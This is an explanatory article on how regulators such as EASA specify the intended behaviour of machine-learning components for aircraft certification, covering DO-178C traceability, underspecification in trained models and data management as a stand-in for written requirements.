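# Specifying the intended behaviour of AI components for certification, and managing the data that stand in for a specification

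## Certification, intended function and components that learn

Certification is the procedure by which a public authority examines a product's design and decides whether the product is safe enough to enter service. It applies to aircraft, medical devices and, in many countries, road vehicles. The company seeking approval, called the applicant, states what each part of the product is for and gathers evidence that the part does that job. The authority weighs the evidence against published rules. Both sides therefore need a description of the job. In conventional engineering, people write this description as requirements, which are short statements that another engineer can read, question and check against the finished product. A machine-learning component learns its behaviour from examples, so much of the description lies in datasets too large for anyone to read through. Regulators and engineers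 are still working out how to specify such components and how to manage the data that stand in for written requirements. Civil aviation has the most detailed guidance so far.

### The rule on intended function

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is the authority for aircraft in the European Union. An applicant and EASA agree on a certification plan that lists the rules that apply and the means of compliance, which are the methods for showing that the design satisfies each rule. A drawing may be enough for a simple item. For other items, the applicant supplies calculations or tests the finished equipment with EASA staff present.

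The two most relevant rules for large aeroplanes are EASA's CS 25.1301 and CS 25.1309. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* requires each item of installed equipment to be of a kind and design "appropriate to its intended function". CS 25.1309 requires any equipment whose improper functioning would reduce safety to "perform as intended under the aeroplane operating and environmental conditions". The American version of CS 25.1309 has had nearly identical wording since August 2024, as the reprint in CustomsMobile's *§ 25.1309* (2025) shows. Older versions were broader. The superseded text in the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Sec. 25.1309 Equipment systems and installations* (2022) required equipment to perform its intended functions "under any foreseeable operating condition", a phrase engineers still use as shorthand for the whole duty.

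In practice the conditions have limits. EASA's guidance on CS 25.1309 starts with the operating limits in the aeroplane's flight manual and adds abnormal and emergency procedures, and weather the aeroplane can reasonably be expected to meet, such as turbulence, lightning and rain. Certification standards and precedent limit the severity of the weather that must be considered. This works well for a pump or a relay, because there are standard test conditions for factors such as vibration and temperature.

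The statement of intended function also has to be specific. EASA's guidance on flight-deck equipment gives the example of an applicant who writes that a new display will "enhance situation awareness". This is too vague, because a terrain map and a primary flight display both do so in different ways. The applicant also has to state what decisions the crew will make using the display, what other information they will combine with it, and what the design assumes about the environment. The statement needs more detail for novel equipment than for familiar equipment.

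### How much evidence

The amount of evidence required depends on what happens if the function fails. Safety engineers list the possible failure conditions, sort them by severity and set a limit on how often each may occur.

| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ (for reference only) |
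| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aeroplane | 10⁻⁹ |

Regulators derived the last figure from historical records, which indicated about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, with roughly a tenth of those due to the aeroplane's systems. They therefore set a target of one in ten million hours for all system failures together. They then assumed, "arbitrarily" in EASA's account, that an aeroplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided the target among them to get one in a billion hours for each.

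Such figures suit parts that wear out or break. A mistake in a requirement or a program, however, is present from the first flight and has an effect only when certain circumstances arise. Engineers used to look for these mistakes by testing a system exhaustively, but a complex system has too many states for that. EASA instead accepts development assurance, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The severity of the failure determines the assurance level, which sets how much of this work the applicant must do.

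The usual route for software is DO-178C, a guidance document that the standards body RTCA published in 2011 and its European counterpart issues as ED-12C. EASA's guidance on airborne software, *AMC 20-115D* (2017), recognises it as an acceptable means of compliance, though not the only one. An applicant who takes this route must meet every objective for the software's level. Levels run from A, for software whose misbehaviour could have the worst effects, down to E, which has no objectives. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, describes what each level adds. At level D, developers must show that the software's high-level requirements refine the system requirements and that the executable program complies with them. Level C adds low-level requirements and checks on the source code. Level B requires someone other than the author to do many of the checks, and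 level A extends this requirement and demands the most thorough testing.

### One requirement, followed downwards

Rob Ashmore, a British defence scientist, uses thrust reversers as an example in the University of York's *The importance of intent*. They turn an engine's thrust forwards to slow the aeroplane after landing, and deploying them in the air is dangerous. At aircraft level, the requirement is simply that the reversers should be available only while the aircraft is on the ground.

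System engineers can't program "on the ground" directly, so they break it down into conditions that sensors can detect. They might fit each main landing-gear leg with a switch that closes under the aeroplane's weight, and treat two closed switches as proof. Because a switch can break, they also accept one closed switch if the wheel on the same leg is turning faster than some threshold. That rule can still fail in a crosswind landing on a wet runway, where the aeroplane may come down on one leg and the wheel may slide over the water without turning, so the engineers add another clause.

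Under DO-178C, the chain might continue into software with a high-level requirement stating the logical condition, which is that both switches are closed, or that one is closed and its wheel speed is above the threshold. Low-level requirements would give the threshold as a number and specify how often the program samples the signals and what it outputs when a signal is missing. A programmer would turn these into perhaps a dozen lines of code. Testers, working from the requirements rather than the code, would then try ordinary cases and edge cases, such as a wheel speed just below the threshold.

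At each step the developers record links between requirements, code and tests. They must be able to follow these links down, to show that every requirement has been implemented and tested, and up, to show that nothing has been added without a requirement. Each line of code should lead back to a requirement, and each requirement to a higher-level one, unless the developers declare the requirement as derived, meaning it arose during development and has no parent.

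A line of code with no requirement behind it is a finding, even if it looks harmless, because it may make the software do something that nobody asked for, that no safety analyst has assessed and that no requirements-based test will exercise. Developers look for such code by running the tests and recording which parts of the program the tests reach. If the tests don't reach a part, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose and should be removed. If the code is there deliberately but switched off in this aircraft, the developer has to explain why it cannot run. At level A the developer must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For "left switch closed and right switch closed", that takes three runs: both closed, only the left open, and only the right open.

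This chain does not prove that software is safe. Holloway and Graydon point out that DO-178C relies heavily on system requirements and a safety assessment that other people produce, and that the guidance seldom explains why meeting its objectives should be enough. If the system engineers leave the wet runway out of the requirements, the software will not account for it, however perfect the tracing. But because the requirements are written down, a reviewer who thinks of aquaplaning can check in a few minutes whether they cover it.

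### A camera that finds the runway

Nobody can write the dozen lines for a system that helps an aeroplane's crew line up with the runway, using a camera in the nose that films the view ahead during the approach. The example is invented, but *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, a set of 2024 slides by Soudain, the manager of EASA's AI programme, lists visual landing guidance among concrete uses of AI in aviation.

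The learned component, the bounded part that contains the trained model and its data processing, receives one camera image at a time. It outputs the positions of the runway's four corners in the image and a flag showing whether a runway is in view. Conventional software uses the corners to calculate how far the aeroplane is from the proper approach path and displays the result to the pilots.

The component could cause harm in two ways. It could output a wrong position marked as valid, for instance by placing the corners around a taxiway parallel to the runway, and the crew could follow the guidance towards the taxiway. Or it could report no runway when one is there, so that the guidance disappears close to the ground, when the crew have least time to deal with it. The first is probably worse because nothing on the display warns the pilots, although the severity class would depend on what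 other instruments they have.

Either event can happen without a malfunction. The camera may work and the processor may execute the program exactly as built, yet the answer may still be wrong because low sun is glaring off wet concrete. Existing safety practice allows for this, since the hazard assessment that EASA describes covers both malfunctions and "normal responses to unusual or abnormal external factors". With a learned component, the second category becomes a large part of the assessment.

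### Learning from labelled examples

Developers usually build the component by supervised learning. They collect many images of approaches, and a person or a tool attaches a label to each image giving the correct answer, which here is the true positions of the four corners. The developers choose a neural network, which for this purpose is a long formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. At first the parameters have arbitrary values, so the output is nonsense.

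Training corrects this by means of a loss, a number that measures how far an output lies from its label. For the runway, the loss might be the sum of the squared distances between the four predicted corners and the four labelled ones. Write *f*(*x*; *θ*) for the network's output on image *x* with parameters *θ*, and *y* for the label. Over *n* examples the average loss is

L(*θ*) = (1/*n*) · Σ loss( *f*(*xᵢ*; *θ*), *yᵢ* )

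A training program calculates this average, usually on small batches of images, adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats until the average stops falling. Developers then freeze the parameters to produce the trained model. In the kind of system that EASA expects to approve first, the model does not change in flight.

The goal is a low average error on the new images that the camera will deliver in service, not just on the training images. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) note in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* that no one can calculate this error, because it covers all possible data. Developers estimate it from labelled images that they kept out of training.

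### Where the written requirements stop

For the runway system, engineers can still specify what the guidance is for at aircraft level, how accurate the displayed deviation must be at system level, and how many pixels of error the learned component may make. In a conventional design, the next layer of requirements would explain how to recognise a runway, but this system has no such layer. Vidot and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the University of Toulouse, use this case to argue that no text or modelling technique can define every way a runway may look across sensors, weather and light. Developers instead supply perhaps millions of images, "betting" that the images will complete the requirements.

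Programmers write the code that loads the frozen parameters and does the arithmetic on the aircraft's computer, and that code can have requirements, traceability links and tests like any other. The gap is therefore limited to the data and the training.

Conventional software checks can all pass even when a learned component does not perform its intended function. A single parameter contributes a little to every output and serves no particular requirement, so it cannot be traced to one. The surrounding code consists mostly of loops that multiply and add, and a handful of images may be enough to execute every line. Complete coverage of that code is therefore no evidence that the component will find a snow-covered runway. A reviewer could also read all the code without finding an unintended function, because the function does not appear as extra lines. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap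 1.0* (2020) describes a network that distinguished pictures of wolves from pictures of dogs fairly accurately by detecting snow in the background.

### EASA's statement of the problem

EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), the agency's plan for bringing AI under its rules, lists "keeping a comprehensive description of the intended behaviour" among the main challenges. EASA holds that existing assurance principles still work for the intended behaviour at a higher level and for implementing the finished model in hardware and software. Between these two levels, the intended behaviour lies in the data sets and knowledge bases that developers use to design the model. This makes it harder to maintain links to the higher-level requirements and to show that the data are complete and correct.

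In the runway example, the three difficulties are easy to tell apart. Traceability is missing if nobody can tell which requirement a batch of night images serves. The data are incomplete if they include no snow-covered runways. They are incorrect if the labels mark the end of the tarmac instead of the painted line pilots need, which shows where landing may begin, and the network will reproduce that error.

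The 2020 version had much the same passage, but there EASA wrote that traceability "may become more challenging", and the 2023 version drops the "may". In 2020 EASA also located the behaviour in the training data and, in part, in "the learning process itself". The 2023 passage leaves out the learning process, which is unfortunate because two networks trained on identical images can disagree about a new one. EASA does cover the choice of model and algorithm elsewhere in its list of challenges. The 2023 version adds the difficulty of describing the operating conditions when the input has very many dimensions, such as an image with hundreds of thousands of pixels.

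The biggest change is the addition of knowledge bases, which are facts and rules that a program can draw conclusions from. In 2020 EASA excluded expert systems of this kind because people still program them in the traditional way. By 2023 some applicants had returned to them because aviation's safety standards were so hard to meet with machine learning, and EASA widened its scope to include them. A reviewer can read a rule such as "a runway has two long parallel edges", which is an advantage, but it is still an open question whether a set of rules is complete, as it is for a set of images.

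EASA describes knowledge and data management as a "proxy for requirements traceability" and makes it part of learning assurance, its term for the planned activities that give confidence in a trained component. The word "proxy" is apt because an engineer who traces a requirement to a line of code can work out what the program will do there. If the link leads instead to ten thousand pictures of wet runways, the engineer learns what the developers showed the network but still has to establish what it will do with a new picture.

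## Why the intended behaviour of a learned component resists complete description

Several obstacles prevent developers from writing a full description of what a learned component should do, though not every obstacle affects every component. One way to test an obstacle is to imagine it gone and ask whether anyone could then finish the description.

### Concepts without a usable definition

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a mainly French group of aerospace, rail and car engineers, discusses how to define "pedestrian". The dictionary definition is "a person going on foot". That leaves out people in wheelchairs, whom a car must also avoid, so the engineer writes "person" instead. The dictionary defines "person" as "human". Each definition replaces one word with another, and none describes anything a camera can measure.

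Any definition outside mathematics has this weakness, as Delseny and colleagues concede. It does little harm when the reader is an engineer who already knows what a person is. But a learned component receives only pixels, and "person" is hard to define in terms of pixels. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017), a study of the main functional-safety standard for road vehicles, also cites evidence that rules only partly capture human categories such as "pedestrian", and that people need examples as well.

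A runway is easier to define than a pedestrian. Airports survey their runways, so the position of each corner on the ground is known. If the camera's position and direction are also known, geometry gives the correct corners in the image, even when snow hides the paint. An engineer could probably settle the awkward cases, such as a runway with one end closed for repairs, in a page of text. But a programmer could not learn from that page how to find the corners when the aeroplane's position is uncertain, which is when the crew most need the component.

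### Knowledge that people cannot put into words

Pilots can find the runway at a glance, but few could write down how they do it. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025), a scheme for classifying AI systems, gives such tacit knowledge as one reason why designers leave behaviour unspecified, and saving time and money as another. *Safe AI* (2022), a paper on assuring AI systems, lists "human intuition or ethical judgement" among the properties that nobody can specify.

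People with tacit knowledge of a task can often judge a result even when they cannot explain how to reach it. A pilot who cannot explain how to recognise a runway can still see that the component has marked a taxiway instead. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) makes a similar point about cars. A reviewer walking through a pedestrian detector could notice bad logic without a specification, because everyone is an expert on pedestrians. This is harder with a neural network, because its logic is not readily readable. People can therefore judge answers one at a time, but doing so does not produce a statement about the answers nobody has looked at.

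### Too many images to list

If nobody can state the rule, listing the right answer for every input is not a practical alternative, because there are too many inputs. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, can take 256¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Nearly all of these images would look like static and will never come from a camera, but nobody can say in terms of pixels which ones will.

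Listing conditions instead of pixels makes the number smaller, but still unmanageable. If engineers name twenty factors, such as the height of the sun, the rain and the runway surface, and allow five values for each, there are 5²⁰ combinations, or about 95 trillion. A million images could cover at most one in 95 million of them. Each added factor multiplies the number of combinations, and statisticians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Because of it, Salay and colleagues doubt that developers can reach the error rates needed for the most dangerous functions just by adding or improving training data.

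A component's intended behaviour can be specified completely, even for a huge number of inputs, when a simple rule covers them all. For example, a program that compares a wheel speed with a threshold may accept billions of values, but its specification fits on one line. The number of possible images matters because nobody has a comparable rule for recognising runways in them.

### Surroundings that keep changing

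*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "open context" for surroundings that are too complex, and change too much over time, for designers to specify fully. Its main example is city streets. New kinds of vehicle will appear, and as people get used to automated cars they will behave differently around them, so the product itself will change the conditions it was designed for. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) adds that the resulting uncertainty is greatest for hazards that arise without any malfunction.

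An airport approach is more predictable than a city street because runway markings follow international standards and pedestrians are rare. Still, airports change their lighting and build new taxiways, so even a complete description would go out of date.

Developers can reduce the problem by restricting where a system works. Burton and colleagues mention cars that drive themselves only on certain stretches of highway in limited weather, or only inside mapped districts, and note that each restriction also removes some of the intended function. A warehouse with a fixed layout would remove most of the problem, but a robot working there would still have to tell a person from a coat on a hook.

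### The semantic gap

Burton and colleagues define the semantic gap as the difference between what people implicitly intend a system to do and the explicit specification from which engineers build it. They give three root causes: the complexity and unpredictability of the system's surroundings, the complexity and unpredictability of the system itself, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system.

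Transferring decisions from people to the system adds another obstacle. Drivers rely on knowledge of the law, ethical judgement and a sense of other people's intentions, and carmakers never had to write these into requirements. When the system takes over the driving, the requirements have to cover them. This is a small problem for the runway component, because the pilots still decide what to do with its guidance.

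Machine learning can produce functions that nobody knows how to specify. Burton and colleagues argue that developers who use it to close the gap no longer have to specify the behaviour, but must instead demonstrate that the learned behaviour matches the intent. They imagine a detector that gives an 83% probability of a pedestrian in one part of a video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human viewer, it gives 26% for a pedestrian and 67% for a road sign. The developers would have to show that jumps like this will not hurt anybody.

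### A missing requirement in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was using to test automated driving killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any marked crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching her classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other", and with each change it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going. Uber's design made no allowance for people who cross the road outside a crossing.

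The missing requirement was only one of several causes. According to the Board, the probable cause was that the safety driver was looking at a phone instead of watching the road. The Board also criticised Uber's safety risk assessment and its supervision of drivers.

None of the obstacles described so far explains the omission. "Pedestrians may cross anywhere" is easy to write and requires no tacit knowledge. Uber surely intended its cars to avoid people wherever they walked, so this was a semantic gap that a careful reader of the requirements could have closed, just as a reviewer might notice a missing case for wet runways. In a learned component, the same mistake could be a training set in which people on the road are nearly always near a crossing. A reviewer would then have no written requirement to question, and would have to think of counting the images that show people away from crossings.

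### Why a training set cannot replace a specification

In both of their papers, Salay and his co-authors argue against relying on examples. Like the aviation guidance, ISO 26262 assumes that every requirement is complete, because otherwise nobody can trace the finished software back to the hazards and show that it deals with them.

A specification is valuable for safety because it covers a whole set of inputs, which may be infinite. Its general form is

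for every *x* in *X*, the output *f*(*x*) satisfies condition *P*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where *X* is the set of all inputs the component may receive. A training set of *n* examples provides only

*f*(*xᵢ*) = *yᵢ* for *i* = 1, …, *n*

Many different functions fit the same training examples but give different outputs for other inputs. Suppose the runway is the longest grey strip in every training image. A network that finds the runway's painted edges and one that picks the longest grey strip will both fit the data perfectly, but they will give different answers at an airport where a taxiway is longer than the runway.

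Training does not count as verification either, because it fits the model to the examples, so a good fit is to be expected. Salay and Czarnecki add that the model may learn peculiarities of the training set, that even a representative set may contain few dangerous situations because these are often rare, and that real conditions may drift away from the data over time.

Salay and Czarnecki also estimated what share of ISO 26262's methods for verifying and testing software would still apply without a specification. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it.

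| Situation | Verification methods that still apply | Testing methods that still apply |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but people can read the implementation | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but people cannot read the implementation | 26% | 97% |

The scores are rough because they depend on the two researchers' judgement of which methods apply. The bottom row is still encouraging, because with a specification nearly all the testing methods would remain usable, even for a network that nobody can read. A neural network used for perception usually lacks a specification and is also unreadable, and the estimate includes no figure for that case.

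According to the 2017 paper, however, a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" can be complete, although abstract, and engineers can trace it to a hazard. They can also write requirements for the data and check the data against them. Traceability fails only at the trained model, as it does for the runway system.

Delseny and colleagues hold that the data set "must be considered as a part of the system specification". They argue that if the images determine what the component does, someone has to review them for correctness, completeness and consistency as strictly as any written requirement. This is compatible with Salay and Czarnecki's position, because Delseny and colleagues do not claim that the images define the intended behaviour in every case. They also warn that a data set can introduce unexpected behaviour.

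*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge et al., 2021), a review of 217 papers, widens the notion of specification to include the learning process. In the extreme case, the specification consists of the data, the training program and all its settings, which together determine one exact network and therefore an output for every possible image. This is in a sense a complete description, but it is no use as a requirement, because the only way to find out what it requires for a new image is to train the network and run it, and the network would then be correct by definition. EASA separates determinism from predictability, which people often confuse: a network with fixed parameters is deterministic, but its output for a new input can still be unpredictable.

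### Models that score alike and behave differently

The fact that many functions fit the training data may matter little if they all behave well on new images. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), a large study mostly by Google researchers, tested whether they do. In the paper's terms, a training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but are not used in training.

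In one experiment, researchers trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, fifty times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They changed only the random seed, a number that controls chance elements such as the initial values of the parameters. They also made thirty versions of BiT, a larger model that another team had already trained on far more images. These versions differed only in the last stage of training. They then tested all the models on ordinary held-out photographs, on copies of those photographs with severe artificial damage, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in varied settings.

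| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out photographs | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Pixelation | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

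The fifty ResNet models were nearly tied in accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the spread was about twenty times as wide on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was also a poor predictor of which models would do best on damaged images, as the correlations were weak and could have been zero. More data and a larger model raised accuracy on every test, but the BiT versions still differed noticeably from one another.

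The models behaved differently even where their scores matched. Two ResNet models picked at random gave different answers for 16% of the ordinary photographs and 51% of those in ObjectNet. Models with similar average scores can make errors on different images, which matters to a certification authority because a component on an aeroplane processes images one at a time.

These tests are arguably too harsh, because a model that is right one time in ten on blurred photographs is useless there whatever its seed, and an applicant would simply exclude such conditions. That objection is harder to make against the study's medical example. The researchers trained ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again varying only the random start of the final training stage. They then tested the versions on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training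 data. Accuracy varied more between versions on these photographs than on the standard test set. The difference was larger than chance would easily explain, although the new camera supplied only 287 images. An airline that replaced the camera in an aeroplane's nose could have the same problem.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a fault in the data. As an example of a data fault, they cite a skin-cancer model that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks predicted cancer in the training images, so any model that made the best use of those images would have learned to use them, and every retraining would repeat the defect. With underspecification, one training run may produce a model that relies on a bad shortcut and the next a model that follows a sound rule, even though both perform equally well on the ordinary test.

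*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) examined error rates on new images from the same source as the test images. After full training, the true error rate varied between runs with different seeds by a standard deviation of only 0.033 percentage points. The seed therefore makes almost no difference to average performance if conditions in service match the test data, but it starts to matter when those conditions change.

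*Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports the same pattern in a modern speech-recognition model adapted six times on 460 hours of clear recordings, with only the seed changed. Word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on held-out speech from the same collection, but by 8.57 points on a different collection, where the run that had done best on the first did worst. The study mainly examined how unequally the model served different groups of speakers. A larger and more varied training set reduced the seed's effect on those inequalities but did not remove it. More data alone doesn't seem to be enough, because going from 100 to 460 hours of similar clear speech made the effect larger. The study covers only English and one family of models.

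Underspecification also affects how developers compare designs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that variation between random seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model is better than another.

For certification, this means that test results for one trained model do not automatically carry over to a second model that the same team trains on the same images. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing explicitly for every required behaviour that the ordinary test does not guarantee. That is sensible, but the tests can cover only the behaviours that somebody has thought of and written down.

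### How functions differ in difficulty

These obstacles affect some functions far more than others. It helps to ask where the correct answer comes from.

| Kind of function | Example | Source of the correct answer | What stays undescribed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known function to approximate | A network that replaces a large table of collision-avoidance advice | The table | Nothing about the function itself |
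| A measurable quantity | The runway's corners in an image | Survey data and geometry | How the quantity appears in every possible image |
| A human judgement | Whether a shape is a pedestrian | People, who may disagree | The edges of the concept, as well as its appearance |
| An open-ended task | A language model that answers a crew's questions | Often no single correct answer | The range of tasks and what makes an answer good |

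When a network approximates a known function, developers can compare the two on any input they choose and need only determine how closely they match. The runway component is harder to specify, but its error is measured in pixels, and two engineers will get the same figure. For a pedestrian detector, no measurement can settle some disputes about the right answer. A language model is harder still to specify because its developers cannot even list in advance the questions it will be asked.

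Porter and colleagues offer a different scale, which runs from 0 to 5 and covers recent AI agents. At level 0, engineers have written all the requirements as rules. At level 3, the system has learned most of them from labelled data, or by trial and error under close control. At level 5, engineers have mostly given the system high-level objectives, and an agent built on a language model may have received no explicit constraints. The scale measures how engineers conveyed the requirements, not how hard they would be to write. A network trained to copy a collision-avoidance table would sit at about level 3, alongside a pedestrian detector, even though the table completely describes the network's intended function. An authority deciding how much evidence to demand would want to know both how the requirements were conveyed and how hard they would be to write.

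### Whether complete specification should remain the aim

EASA would keep the established methods for everything except the design of the model. McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues take a similar view in *The Safety of Autonomy A Systematic Approach*, writing that autonomy "does not subvert existing safety processes", although those processes need additional methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. Tambon and colleagues are more pessimistic and conclude that most of the earlier standards do not apply to systems that use machine learning.

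Salay and colleagues would let a standard require conventional programming wherever engineers can specify a function fully. For perception, they say the requirement for a complete specification "must be relaxed", with partial specifications, such as a maximum height for a pedestrian, used where possible.

These positions overlap. Salay and colleagues agree that the top-level requirement can be complete, and EASA agrees that data have to stand in for the detail below it. EASA also plans for measures to reduce the risk that remains when nobody can explain the model well enough, which amounts to accepting an incomplete description. An alternative from the FAA, the Overarching Properties, explicitly requires the defined behaviour to be "correct and complete with respect to the desired behavior". But Tambon and colleagues note that the scheme is hard to enforce because it has no clear checklist,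 and that few had adopted it by 2021.

EASA's approach relies heavily on managing the data well, but Salay and colleagues think this is unlikely to be enough for the most dangerous functions, and would require protection in the design of the surrounding system. They suggest, among other things, running two recognisers with different models and training sets, and treating any disagreement between them as a warning. This seems safer for severe hazards, but it is hard to do. Delseny and colleagues point out that developers would have to estimate how often two learned components fail together, and nobody has a good way to do that yet. They suggest that in some cases a conventional program could monitor the learned one. The runway system, for example, could compare its guidance with the radio landing aid at airports that have one.

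## How assurance frameworks use data and knowledge management

Because nobody can write the description out in full, regulators and standards bodies examine how developers build a learned component and ask for evidence at each stage, much of it about data. The most detailed scheme is in the second issue of EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, published in March 2024. Level 1 systems, such as the runway component, assist a person who makes every decision. Level 2 systems can act on their own, overseen by a person who can override them.

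### From requirements to a tested component

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm goes down from requirements to code, and the right arm goes back up through tests of each layer. EASA adds a second V, making a W. The first V goes down from requirements to data and training, then up through tests of the trained model. The second goes down as programmers put the model on the aircraft's computer, then up to the system requirements. Conventional parts, such as the software that drives the display, follow their own V alongside the W.

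The W starts with what the system engineers need from the learned component. The component's developers turn these needs into requirements for accuracy, speed, safety and security, and for recognising images from outside the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions they designed for. They also define that domain and state what the data must be like. For example, a system requirement to work at dusk might become a range of sun heights and a requirement for images from across that range, with corner labels accurate to two pixels. Experts in both the aircraft system and the component review the result before the data team receives it.

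The data team collects images, labels them, cleans them and divides them into three sets. Developers use the training set to adjust the model's parameters and the validation set to compare versions of the model. They have no access to the test set until the model is ready. The data team checks its work against the data requirements at each stage. It also records every operation so that another engineer could rebuild the sets from the original recordings.

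Before training begins, the developers record the type of network, the loss function, how they will choose the starting values, and the results they will accept. They also confirm that the component will not keep learning in service, because EASA does not currently accept systems that do. Setting the acceptable results in advance matters because a team that has seen its scores may be tempted to choose a threshold just below them.

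The developers then train a model, measure its performance on the validation set, and change the settings and retrain until the results are good enough. They pass on the model and a record of how its errors fell during training.

The developers then run the model on the test set and send the measured performance to the safety engineers, who compare it with the performance assumed in the hazard assessment. The developers also add sensor noise to see how far the output moves, and try images from outside the design conditions. If the results are poor, the team goes back to the data or the training plan. But developers who use test results to improve a model have in effect started training on the test set. EASA warns that they may then need a new, independent test set, which for the runway team could mean paying for more flights.

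Once the model passes, the developers write a final description of it, which serves as the specification for the second V. Programmers then convert the model for the aircraft's computer, perhaps with simpler arithmetic so that it runs fast enough. They can follow DO-178C for this, although EASA says graphics processors will need their own guidance. The converted model must match the original within a stated tolerance, so engineers run the same test images through it on the target computer. They also connect it to the real camera and test it against the component's requirements.

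Near the end of the second V, independent reviewers who did not manage the data confirm that the design conditions and data sets were right for the job. They can start earlier, but they can finish only after the model has worked on its target computer, because some defects in the data show up only there. For instance, if the installed camera produces darker pictures than the one that filmed the training flights, the reviewers should send the team back to the data. After this review, the system engineers verify each requirement they handed down at the start.

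### Records in place of a direct link

The W shows what EASA meant in its 2023 roadmap by knowledge and data management as a stand-in for requirements traceability. In the thrust-reverser example, an engineer could trace a wheel-speed threshold directly to the line of code that applies it. The runway component needs several links instead. The requirement to work at dusk leads to a range of sun heights, which leads to a data requirement and then to a batch of images. Each image is linked to a flight, a camera and a labeller. An auditor can follow these links in either direction.

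The traceability links stop at the model's parameters, because no parameter implements a particular requirement. Developers therefore have to test whether the model meets each requirement. For a requirement about dusk, they run the model on the dusk images in the test set and count the errors. The result supports a claim about dusk images in general only if those test images are a fair sample.

This arrangement gives a reviewer about half the benefits of conventional traceability. The reviewer can still find requirements that have no supporting data, and data that match no requirement, such as a batch of helicopter approaches that came with a purchased collection. But tracing no longer exposes unintended functions in the same way, because a network can learn a harmful shortcut from images that are all properly documented. The network trained on the wolf-and-dog collection would have learned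 to look for snow even if every picture had a documented origin.

The W-shaped process also produces many derived requirements. Suppose the developers find that accuracy falls sharply when vibration blurs the image beyond a certain point, so they write a requirement limiting blur. This requirement is derived because no higher-level requirement mentions blur. EASA expects the applicant to pass every derived requirement to the system and safety engineers, who may realise that the guidance will disappear in turbulence, when the crew are busiest. This is probably the most valuable part of the scheme, because the people who assess hazards learn what the developers discovered during training.

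EASA has adjusted its account of the problem since 2023. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the "data and learning process" behind it. The corresponding passage in the 2023 roadmap had left out the learning process. EASA may also be changing what stands in for the specification. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous essay on the opening chapters of EASA's proposed third issue, reports that EASA now uses "proxy" for the operational domain and the operational design domain. In that version, a developer can show that an output arose inside the declared conditions. This is easier to check than a link through the data, but it is a weaker claim, because a component can be well inside its declared conditions and still wrongly mark a taxiway.

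### What EASA's documents oblige an applicant to do

None of EASA's guidance on learned components is binding yet. In the concept paper, EASA calls the guidance a first set of objectives and states that following it does not guarantee approval. The guidance can still affect an individual project, because EASA may refer to it in a certification review item, a document that records how the agency and an applicant will handle an unusual feature. EASA published a special condition on the trustworthiness of machine-learning systems in April 2022, and wrote in its 2023 roadmap that Level 1 applications in general aviation were going through certification under that condition.

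The second issue covers supervised learning and begins to cover unsupervised learning, in which the training data have no labels. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. EASA also limits how critical the component may be. With supervised learning, no part of the component may need assurance level A or B, and with unsupervised learning, EASA will at first accept only level D. Applicants can normally assign a part a lower level if another part backs it up, but EASA does not allow this inside a learned component. If a wrong runway position marked as valid counted as a hazardous failure, the component would need level B, and EASA would not accept it for now.

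In practice, the second issue does not cover generative models, which produce text or images. EASA's wider plan groups large language models with hybrid AI, which combines learning with rules or other techniques, and the second issue does not yet cover that group.

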